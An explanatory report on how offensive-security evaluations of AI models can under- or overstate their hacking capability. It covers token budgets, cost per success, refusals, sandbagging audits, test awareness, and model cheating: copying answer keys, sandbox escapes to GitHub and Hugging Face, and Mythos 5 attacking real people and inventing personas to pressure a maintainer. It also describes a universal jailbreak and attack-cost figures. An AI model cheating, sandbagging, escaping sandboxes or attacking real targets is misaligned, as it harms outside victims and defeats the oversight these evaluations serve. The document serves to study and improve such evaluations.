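Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge in the company's tests. It was also more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, and good at turning partial access into a complete attack. It made some progress on FrontierCyber but solved nothing. Irregular concluded that the strongest closed models still had a clear advantage on the hardest tests.

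This agrees with the official ranking, which puts Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the leading American models. It gives little reason to think that a better setup would bring Kimi K3 close to the frontier. But Irregular's post on Kimi K3 gives no success rates for the three suites and doesn't describe its scaffold. If Irregular used a plain scaffold too, both evaluators could have underestimated the model in the same way. The ranking is therefore better supported than any claim about what Kimi K3 can't do.

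UK AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open-weight models once the weights were public. As of late October, *Updates on AISI's work* listed no such test. The test would fill some gaps in the joint assessment, but if "the same basis" again means no model-specific elicitation, it would not address the practitioners' objection.

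## Token budgets

An evaluator can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. Most tests cap the tokens a model can use, and a model that reaches the cap gets the same score as one that lacks the skill to solve the task. In May 2026, AISI reported GPT-5.5's results on six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt but sometimes failed the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too.

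Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computing power used to train it.

### Why a cap hits long tasks hardest

AISI's caps count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Before each command, the model rereads a growing record of its earlier work, so late commands use far more tokens than early ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI estimated that agents on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, used about 473,000 tokens in 50 turns and about 16 million in 250. Five times as many turns therefore took about 34 times as many tokens. At that rate of growth, 2.5 million tokens would last about 100 turns.

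Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, looked at 78 narrow cyber tasks and 211 software tasks and recorded the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. These rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^a, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the length of a task doubles the tokens it needs if *a* is 1, and raises them by about 60% if *a* is 0.7. AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise much faster with task length than the formula implies, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

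A fixed cap therefore cuts off only long tasks. No model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped each run at 25 million would have recorded no complete attacks from any of them, including Mythos Preview. Extra attempts wouldn't have changed that result. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but none of the ten would have finished.

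### Capability curves

AISI plots a model's score against the tokens it has used and calls the result a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the token cap, the score is a lower limit on what the model can do.

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published the first clear evidence that this was happening in hacking tests, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation ran older and newer models on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier models had mostly wasted extra tokens because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The two teams couldn't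 tell how much the models contributed and how much the scaffolds did, though the models they compared had the same type of scaffold.

AISI found the same pattern on its cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased their progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker needs no technical skill to raise the budget. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, and AISI later reported an average of 16 for its full-length runs. Using a better model made more difference than raising the budget, since GPT-4o averaged only 1.7 steps at 10 million tokens.

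McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether the curves had flattened. They compared each model's score at the cap with its score at half the cap, and counted a curve as still rising if it was gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's narrow tasks, all ten models' curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. But the threshold is low enough that, with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes in the second half of the budget would meet it.

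On The Last Ones, three of five models' scores were still rising at the token cap. Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low one, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Sonnet 4.5's plateau is useful evidence for a low-risk finding because it makes a shortage of tokens an unlikely explanation for the model's poor result.

### Five points per doubling

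On AISI's tasks, the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. If *B₀* is the starting budget and *k* is the gain per doubling, the success rate at a larger budget *B* is:

success at *B* = success at *B₀* + *k* × log₂(*B* / *B₀*)

This makes sense if the tasks in a suite need very different amounts of work, because each doubling of the token budget would then be enough for the model to solve another batch of tasks.

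AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or 4.64 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 percentage points, so *k* is 25 ÷ 4.64, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 20% or more. An evaluator with a 2-million-token cap would report 5%, and one with a 10-million-token cap would report 17.5%, so both would conclude that the model was below the threshold. An evaluator with a 50-million-token cap would report 30% and conclude that it was well above. Under the formula, the score reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens.

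The straight line can't continue forever. In this example, it falls below zero under about 1 million tokens and rises above 100% past about 410 billion. A real curve has to bend before then, and it will flatten early if the model can't do some of the tasks at any budget.

Two measurements also don't determine the shape of the curve between or beyond them. The table compares the straight line with an S-shaped curve through the same two points, in which each doubling multiplies the odds of success by the same amount.

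| Token budget | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 13% |
| 20 million | 23% | 19% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% | 40% |
| 800 million | 52% | 72% |

The model passes the 20% threshold at 20 million tokens on only one of the two curves. By 800 million tokens the curves are 20 points apart, so an evaluator who has tested only up to 50 million can say little about an attacker willing to use 16 times as many. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with smaller ones.

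### Time horizons and trends

AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens for its published time horizons. This allows comparisons with older models, and without a cap the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. AISI acknowledges that results under the cap understate what models can do.

The July study estimated that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14, and that of one other recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is shaky because it exceeds the suite's longest task, which is 12 hours. But the 4-hour figure is well within the range of the tasks, and it is still a sixfold increase.

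A tight token cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the time horizon's doubling time as 67 to 91 days with the lower cap and 40 to 50 days with the higher one. Over a year, doubling every 80 days would multiply the time horizon by about 24, and doubling every 45 days would multiply it by about 280. A few models are too little evidence to expect either rate to last that long, but a security team that plans around the slower trend may have much less time than it expects.

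Other testers' time horizons also depend on their token budgets. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. That estimate is for a budget of 2 million tokens and a 50% success rate, so it isn't comparable with either of AISI's.

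### What the cap does to comparisons

Most low-risk findings compare one model with another, and a token cap distorts these comparisons less if it affects both models equally. The AI Security Institute used the 2.5-million-token cap when it found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. When it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. The small budget therefore doesn't seem to explain the four- and five-month lags on narrow tasks. It does affect the success rates behind those lags, because both models in a pair could do more with more tokens.

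A small token budget would have changed how the models compared on the ranges. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, but it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. If AISI had stopped every run at around step 7, GLM-5.2 would have looked like one of the best hacking models in the test. A tight cap can therefore understate both every model's capability and the gap between a weaker model and the leaders.

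### Cost per success

Irregular proposes choosing a budget based on cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. METR describes an equivalent measure, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. For example, if an attempt costs $10 and works one time in five, a success costs $50 on average.

The table shows how this changes with the cap, using invented results for 50 attempts at one hard task. For simplicity, every attempt uses its whole budget, at a price of 20 cents per million tokens.

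| Token cap | Cost of 50 attempts | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $50 | 0 | No successes |
| 10 million | $100 | 2 | $50 |
| 25 million | $250 | 10 | $25 |
| 50 million | $500 | 12 | $42 |

With a very small token budget, the model rarely gets far enough to succeed, so nearly all the money is wasted. As the budget grows, more attempts have time to finish and the cost per success falls. It eventually rises again, because in most of the attempts still running, the model has already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular found this dip in cost in their data and suggest that evaluators use it to avoid paying for unproductive tokens.

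Evaluators can fill in every row from one set of runs. They can give every attempt the largest budget and
count how many had succeeded by the time they reached each smaller one, as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does with other hacking tests. METR cautions that this works only if the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. An agent that knows it has little time may try a quicker approach.

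The dip shows where an attacker gets the best value for money, but the model may be able to do more with a larger budget. In the example, it succeeded two more times between 25 million and 50 million tokens. A criminal who will take any victim might stop at 25 million, but a spy who needs to get into one particular network would keep going. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model can't do something has to test well past the dip.

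### What attackers can afford

In the March study, an attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost up to $20 for most hard challenges and nearly $100 for a few. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2.

An attacker cares more about the cost per success than the cost per run. If Kimi K3's runs on The Last Ones cost as much as GLM-5.2's, a complete attack would cost about $460, based on its one success in ten attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%, which would put the cost anywhere from $2,300 down to $115.

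More capable models can attack harder targets at similar cost. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at about $50.

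These are small sums for a criminal business. If a skilled hacker charged $50 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones would cost $1,000, enough for eleven runs with Opus 4.6. A gang that expects a ransom of even a few thousand dollars could afford that. A government with $1 million could pay for nearly 12,000 such runs, or put more than a trillion tokens into a few very long ones. Real attacks have other costs, such as finding a way in and paying people to supervise. But no ordinary criminal would stop at 2.5 million tokens to save money, and a state could pay for far more than 100 million.

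Evaluators have to pay for many tasks, while an attacker may care about only one target. But five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow tasks would cost only about $4,800 per model, at the March average of $10 per attempt. An academic who wants to test dozens of models might struggle to pay for that. For a government institute assessing a single model, it's a minor expense, even on CAISI's budget of $10 million a year.

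### Where more tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens sometimes barely improved scores on tasks other than hacking. On HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. Nearly doubling the usual maximum on SWE-Bench Pro also added 0.3 points, and going from 7.3 million to 10 million on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, added 1.3. The gain was larger on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though the test used only 12 problems.

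AISI's explanation is that tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run an exploit, see whether it works, and try something else if it doesn't, whereas a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback. The starting budget also matters. AISI found that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%, so the gains above are tiny partly because the usual budgets were already large.

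METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and McFadyen and colleagues cite it among the studies that found little or no gain from extra test-time compute. AISI and Irregular accept that, given METR's results, continued gains at high budgets may not extend to all software engineering.

But METR researchers have also predicted plateaus that didn't appear. joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the researchers expected early models to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Single long attempts usually did, but the best result from many attempts kept improving. The post calls the limits of token scaling "currently unclear" to METR.

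Scores on some hacking tests level off too. *Beyond Success Rate* found that most models had solved nearly all the Cybench challenges they were going to solve within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, was still solving new ones after 800. An evaluator who chose a limit that suited most models would have underestimated this one. That matters because criminals can run cheap open-weight models like it in large numbers.

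### Minimum informative budgets

A low score is good evidence of inability only if more tokens wouldn't have raised it much. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a poor result reflects the model's ability and not just the cap. To find one, AISI checks whether a model's reach has stopped growing as the budget rises. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes one-off lucky successes.

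Suppose a model can solve 30 tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, 36 with 20 million, and 37 with either 40 million or 80 million. A budget of 40 million would then be large enough for that model on those tasks, but it might not be for the next model, which may make better use of a long run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar precaution, in which METR checks after each set of runs whether the model had enough tokens.

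In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest token budget a model will have once it is in use, and that tests for dangerous capabilities use that budget. This could work for a closed-weight model, whose developer controls the service. An open-weight model has no largest budget, because anyone who downloads it can run it for as long as they can pay for the electricity and hardware. Evaluators of open-weight models need to find the point where a larger budget stops improving performance, or report that they haven't found it.

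Readers can't check any of this unless evaluators publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources reporting scores on the five non-cyber benchmarks in their study gave no token limit. Government findings are only partly better. CAISI and AISI state that Kimi K3 had 100 million tokens for each run at The Last Ones, but they don't show whether it was still making progress at that point. They give no token limit for ExploitBench, so a reader can't tell whether Kimi K3 would have built a working exploit for any of the 41 flaws if allowed to continue.

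## Refusals, deliberate underperformance and cheating

Better scaffolds and bigger token budgets don't help if a model refuses a task, fails it on purpose or breaks the rules of the test. These behaviours can raise or lower its score.

| What the model does | Effect on its score |
|---|---|
| Refuses the task | Too low |
| Underperforms deliberately | Too low |
| Cheats, and nobody notices | Too high |
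| Cheats, and the evaluators count the attempt as a failure | Too low, if the model could have solved the task within the rules |

When a leading model cheats on a test, its inflated score can give false reassurance about its rivals by making them look further behind than they are.

### Refusals

AISI saw how refusals can obscure a model's abilities when it analysed 6,390 transcripts of its own hacking tests. Each transcript logs one attempt, including the instructions, the model's comments, its commands and their results. Nine models from two developers made ten attempts at each of 71 narrow tasks. One model, labelled B4, never engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It kept entering apologies into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These attempts counted as ordinary failures in the pass rate. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether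 B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

Other models gave up less openly, working on a task for a while before ending with a claim that it was impossible, a request for help or instructions for the user to follow. These attempts are hard to classify because the model may have reached the limit of its ability or may only have needed a better prompt.

How much refusals lower a model's score depends on whether it refuses at random. Suppose a model would solve a task 40% of the time but refuses 30% of attempts at random. Its average success rate falls to 28%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts only falls from 99% to 96%. Retrying solves this problem, as AISI found with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model always refuses the same tasks, more attempts don't raise its score.

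Removing the safeguards is a more reliable fix, but for closed-weight models it requires the developer's help. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic says its standard practice is to run hacking tests on models without the cyber safeguards used in their released versions. Even with a developer's filters disabled, a model can still refuse because of its training, so evaluators still have to check the transcripts for refusals.

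If evaluators can't remove a model's safeguards, they can only test the model and its safeguards together. The result may accurately show what a customer can get from the model today, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability. Both evaluators and attackers can try to train the refusals out of an open-weight model without asking anyone.

Refusals probably did little to lower the official scores of the recent Chinese models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both tried to build exploits when CAISI asked them to. Leaving safeguards on for the American models would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

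### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Bloom and Cooney warn in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that if a model can do this reliably, its developer may give it weaker safeguards than it needs.

AISI has tested whether evaluators would notice deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team had to work out which ones. The second team got only one of the five right, according to a summary by Jordan and Joseph, two of the researchers.

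The teams tried ten methods. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that reading transcripts and questioning the models mostly failed, because the first team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones very closely. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising, but decoy models set off false alarms. The most effective method was fine-tuning on a correct solution from the same test, which restored full performance in every case with a single example.

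Fine-tuning also improved the honest models, so it was a poor way to tell which models had been sandbagging. This may not matter to evaluators who only want to know what a model can do. AISI still considers detection important because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways.

Outside testers often lack the access that fine-tuning requires, except with open-weight models. The method should suit narrow cyber tasks, which have known solutions, but AISI warns that it may be infeasible for open-ended tasks where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect performance. The game also used models that had been trained to underperform. A model that sandbagged without such training would probably have to reason about when and how to fail, which might make it easier to catch.

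No confirmed case of sandbagging in a government cyber test appears to be public. Bloom and Cooney describe how the AISI team that tests hacking and autonomy searched 2,700 agent runs from early 2025 for sandbagging. An automated monitor flagged 12 runs, and the researchers judged all 12 to be false alarms.

In trials on staged transcripts, the monitor caught 84% of the sandbagging. At that detection rate, finding no cases in 2,700 runs would put the true rate below about 0.13%. But the researchers had told the staged models to leave notes about their strategy. A model that never mentioned its plan would be much harder to catch, so the search is good evidence only against sandbagging that models mention openly, in models from early 2025.

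Sandbagging well is also difficult. A model has to recognise the test and fail by a believable amount on every attempt, because a single success can change the finding, as one did for Kimi K3.

### Knowing that it's a test

AI models may find it easy to recognise a test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off from other systems. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

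A model that notices it is being tested won't necessarily do worse. In the 2025 search, Bloom and Cooney describe a model that realised its environment was a mock-up and tried to raise its score by looking for the answer in the test's own files.

A model's belief about whether its targets are real can also affect whether it attacks. In summer 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its hacking test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet by mistake and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 first reached the same conclusion but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, while a newer research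 prototype stopped.

The prototype's caution is good behaviour, but it complicates testing. Such a model might do worse on more realistic simulated networks, even though its hacking ability is the same.

### How often models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI used another language model to look for cheating in its cyber tests and found attempts by all five models it examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

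| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. But these are rates of attempted cheating, and many attempts may have gained the model nothing. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends a good deal on the details of a model's training.

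Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was not a reliable way to detect it. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes admitted an action while claiming that the rules allowed it. Checking the reasoning they wrote while working was not much better. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases.

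### Scoring the cheats that evaluators catch

METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks, not hacking. In METR's usual scaffold, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested, and the time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
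| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. One problem is that it has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, so discarding the cheating attempts removed much of the most important evidence.

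A model's score depends on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model tries ten tasks, solves four within the rules, cheats on four and fails two. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators discard those four tasks and 80% if cheating counts as success. The share it could have solved without cheating is between 40% and 80%. Before calling the model low-risk, evaluators should check whether that finding would still hold if the score were 80%. Better still, they could close the loophole and rerun the four tasks.

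METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be right, but METR was relying on evidence from outside its own measurement, some of it from the developer.

### When cheating is itself hacking

Marking a cheat as a failure makes sense for a programming test, but less so for a hacking test if the model had to hack something to cheat. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros* describes an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal evaluation and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for information that would help them with the test. An evaluator who scored only the assigned task could record this as a failure, even though breaking into a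 real company is much stronger evidence of danger than solving most puzzles.

Kimi K3 cheated in a way that required much less skill. In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security reported that the model had reached the open internet from a sandbox built by AISI. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model fetched the benchmark's answer key from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and read the solution instead of working it out.

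Frontier Security ran this test itself, using AISI's software. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the company had not intentionally enabled internet access, and the software's makers replied that users are responsible for configuring it.

Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, argued that the lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model" (The Straits Times, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*). Downloading an answer key is weak evidence that the model is good at hacking, because it shows only that the model may ignore the purpose of an exercise, not that it can break into anything.

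The episode doesn't give much reason to think CAISI and AISI underestimated Kimi K3 either. If the model had copied answers in their tests without anyone noticing, its scores would have been too high, and ExploitBench gives no credit for copied flags anyway.

### What transcript review can catch

Evaluators rely on transcripts to find most of these problems, but there are too many to read. Many of AISI's 6,390 transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. Its researchers read a sample of failed attempts, then measured simple properties of the whole set, such as length and how often each model used its tools. For part of the set, they also searched for telltale phrases and had a language model label the messages.

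The simple measurements helped reveal possible problems. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, which led the researchers to the thousands of apologies. They also found that three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, which suggests that the scaffold or prompts may not have suited those models.

AISI acknowledged that it had no fixed procedure for the manual reading, and that its language model judged messages one at a time, so the model could miss a problem that only shows over several steps. AISI also acknowledged that it couldn't tell which failures would disappear with a different prompt or agent. This limit matters most for a low-risk finding, because an attacker would try to fix such failures.

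Reading transcripts can reveal a refusal or a broken tool, but the auditing game suggests that it can miss a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one, because the transcript looks like honest failure. Transcript checks may also be getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people and software catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

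### AISI's incident in July 2026

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, in which seven models attempted an existing cyber range and a new one. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do.

AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

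AISI had accidentally made some of the runs harder with a faulty prompt, which led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Faulty tasks can also distort scores, because a model that fails one may look weaker than it is.

The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Calculations that treat ten attempts as independent trials depend on this not happening. Help from an earlier run could raise a later score, and an agent distracted by an unrelated target could waste tokens and score lower.

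AISI later studied why Mythos 5 had carried on. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked as often as before, and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. Its statements about whether it was in a test therefore did not reliably predict what it would do.

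After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 during the pause, so the incident may have delayed British testing of the strongest open-weight model at the time.

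### Does isolation make the tests less realistic?

Stricter isolation protects outsiders, but real attackers' agents can use the internet to download tools, read manuals and look up known flaws. AISI had left internet access on for this reason, and Diario TI points out that a test that blocks every difficult route in advance may understate what a model could do for an attacker. The article suggests starting with simulated networks and copies of real services, then allowing approved destinations with decoy data, and using real outside systems only in exceptional cases.

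Evaluators could avoid much of the loss by putting the usual tools and manuals inside the test environment. AISI says its new controls are meant to preserve realism, and it already used fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. Other parts of the internet are harder to reproduce, such as a flaw description published last week or people an agent might deceive.

A lower score under stricter controls could therefore have two causes. The model may have lost information that a real attacker would have, which makes the score too low, or it may have lost access to published answers, which makes the score more accurate. If live monitoring stops a run because the agent left the permitted area, the evaluators also have to decide whether to count that run as a failure.

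AISI could measure the effect by retesting models from before the incident on the same tasks. Otherwise, comparisons between scores from before and after the change will be hard to interpret. For example, an open-weight model tested under the new controls may look further behind a closed model tested last spring partly because it had less access to the internet.

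## Whether a finding holds for the released model

A test covers one version of a model, with the safeguards, tools and prices at the time. By the time an attacker uses the model, its developer may have trained it further or changed its filters. If its weights are public, other people may have altered it. Running it may also have become cheaper. Any of these changes can make a low-risk finding wrong, even if it was right when the evaluators wrote it.

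### New versions under the same name

Developers save many checkpoints of a model during training, and outsiders who test the model before release may get one that isn't final. AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and later received a newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and was the first model to complete the industrial range, "Cooling Tower".

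Luck could explain the difference on The Last Ones, and AISI didn't say what Anthropic had changed. But the newer version did better on both ranges, and AISI took this as a sign that capability can improve a lot without a new model release. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated industrial attack, but a month later a model with the same name could, so a utility company still relying on the April finding would have been wrong.

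The published results for GPT-5.5 also changed within weeks. The AISI results in OpenAI's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, differ from those in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarizes AISI's own publication.

| Source of the AISI result | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Average success on expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
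| OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 | 66.7% |
| Digital Watch's summary | 2 of 10 | 71.4% |
| AISI's post of May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |

The first two sources give the same expert score for the older GPT-5.4, 52.4%, so AISI probably reran or rescored GPT-5.5 alone. It may have tested a later checkpoint. The differences on the range could be luck, since equally good models would show a gap at least as large as one success against three in 58% of comparisons. All three results support the conclusion that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack, so the change matters much less than it would have if the first result had been zero.

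The two institutes may not have tested the exact model that customers received. OpenAI gave both of them a "representative launch checkpoint" and a second version trained to refuse fewer hacking requests. CAISI's experts used the launch version for their hands-on testing and switched to the second when the first refused. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but the finding is then based on a mix of two models.

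Updates can also make a model worse at some kinds of hacking. In OpenAI's 15 simulated attack scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12, GPT-5.4 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in 14.

### Findings that depend on safeguards

OpenAI rates GPT-5.5's cyber capability as High, one level below Critical, and argues that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model screens those and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep triggering these checks.

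AISI's expert testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

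OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. This is some evidence that the fixes worked, but known attacks are easier to block than new ones. The public has independent evidence that the earlier safeguards failed, but only OpenAI's own report that the final ones work.

Safeguards can also change even if the model's ability doesn't. OpenAI tests how often its models follow its cyber policy, using difficult prompts drawn partly from real use. On the prompts from real use, GPT-5.4 failed 3.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 failed 7.2% of the time. The increase shows that test results for one model's refusals can't be assumed to hold for the next model. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 is easier to misuse, because some of the failures may be refusals of legitimate requests.

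Customers don't all get the same safeguards either. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets verified defenders do riskier work, such as searching for software flaws on a large scale. A low-risk finding about the public version doesn't cover what a criminal could do with a verified user's account.

If someone finds a weakness in a closed-weight model, the developer can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model.

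### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses those options. The AI Security Institute notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, so a finding about an open-weight model should cover what the model could do if someone removed its refusals and gave it some extra training.

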